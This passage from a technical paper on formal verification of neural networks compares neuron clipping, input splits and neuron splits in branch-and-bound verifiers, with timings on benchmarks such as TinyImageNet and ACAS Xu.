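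These networks have too many neurons for the verifier to apply complete clipping to every one, so it selects the undecided neurons whose relaxations seem to loosen the output bound most. On TinyImageNet, clipping 20 neurons per layer took 15.1 seconds and 342 subproblems per instance. Clipping every neuron reduced the subproblems to 278 but increased the time to 22.7 seconds. On lsnc, by contrast, the total time fell steadily as the share of clipped neurons rose, from 13.4 seconds with none clipped to 7.7 seconds with all clipped.

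### Whether a switch between split types still pays

One argument for splitting the input first was that verifiers recompute all their bounds after an input split but hardly any after a neuron split. Clipping weakens this argument because a neuron split can now tighten bounds throughout the network within the time limit. As a rough estimate, if a neuron split settles c neurons in each branch instead of one, the toy model's switching point rises from $d/\ln 2$ to $c \, d/\ln 2$. For five inputs and c = 2, a verifier should stop splitting the input at about 14 undecided neurons per box instead of 7.

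Bunel and colleagues point out that input cuts are only a small share of the possible branching decisions in a large network. DCut also weakens this objection to input splits, because it can cut the input along the line of any undecided neuron. An ACAS Xu verifier could then choose among up to 300 cuts instead of five. But each cut requires solving a linear program, which made DCut slower on most instances.

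Even with clipping, input splits don't replace neuron splits. In the max(x, y) example, one neuron split proves the property, but a verifier that splits only the input and clips with the output line can't finish the proof. On the square piece with side δ at the corner (1, 1), the output is at most $(x + y + \delta)/2$. This proves the property where x + y ≤ 2 − δ and leaves a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1 − δ, 1) and (1, 1 − δ). The smallest box around this triangle is the whole piece, and y − x still ranges from −δ to δ, so neither form of clipping makes progress.

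We don't yet know how much switching between kinds of split would add to clipping, because Zhou and colleagues use only one kind on each benchmark. Hjort and Rezine propose switching between verifiers instead, with a less computationally demanding one for most instances and DCut for properties that suit it, but they leave this to future work. Most ACAS Xu instances finish in about a second with or without clipping, so a benefit would be hard to see there. The quadrotor property is a better test because it still took over a billion subproblems with complete clipping. Counting the neurons still undecided in the smallest boxes would show whether neuron splits could have ended the search sooner.
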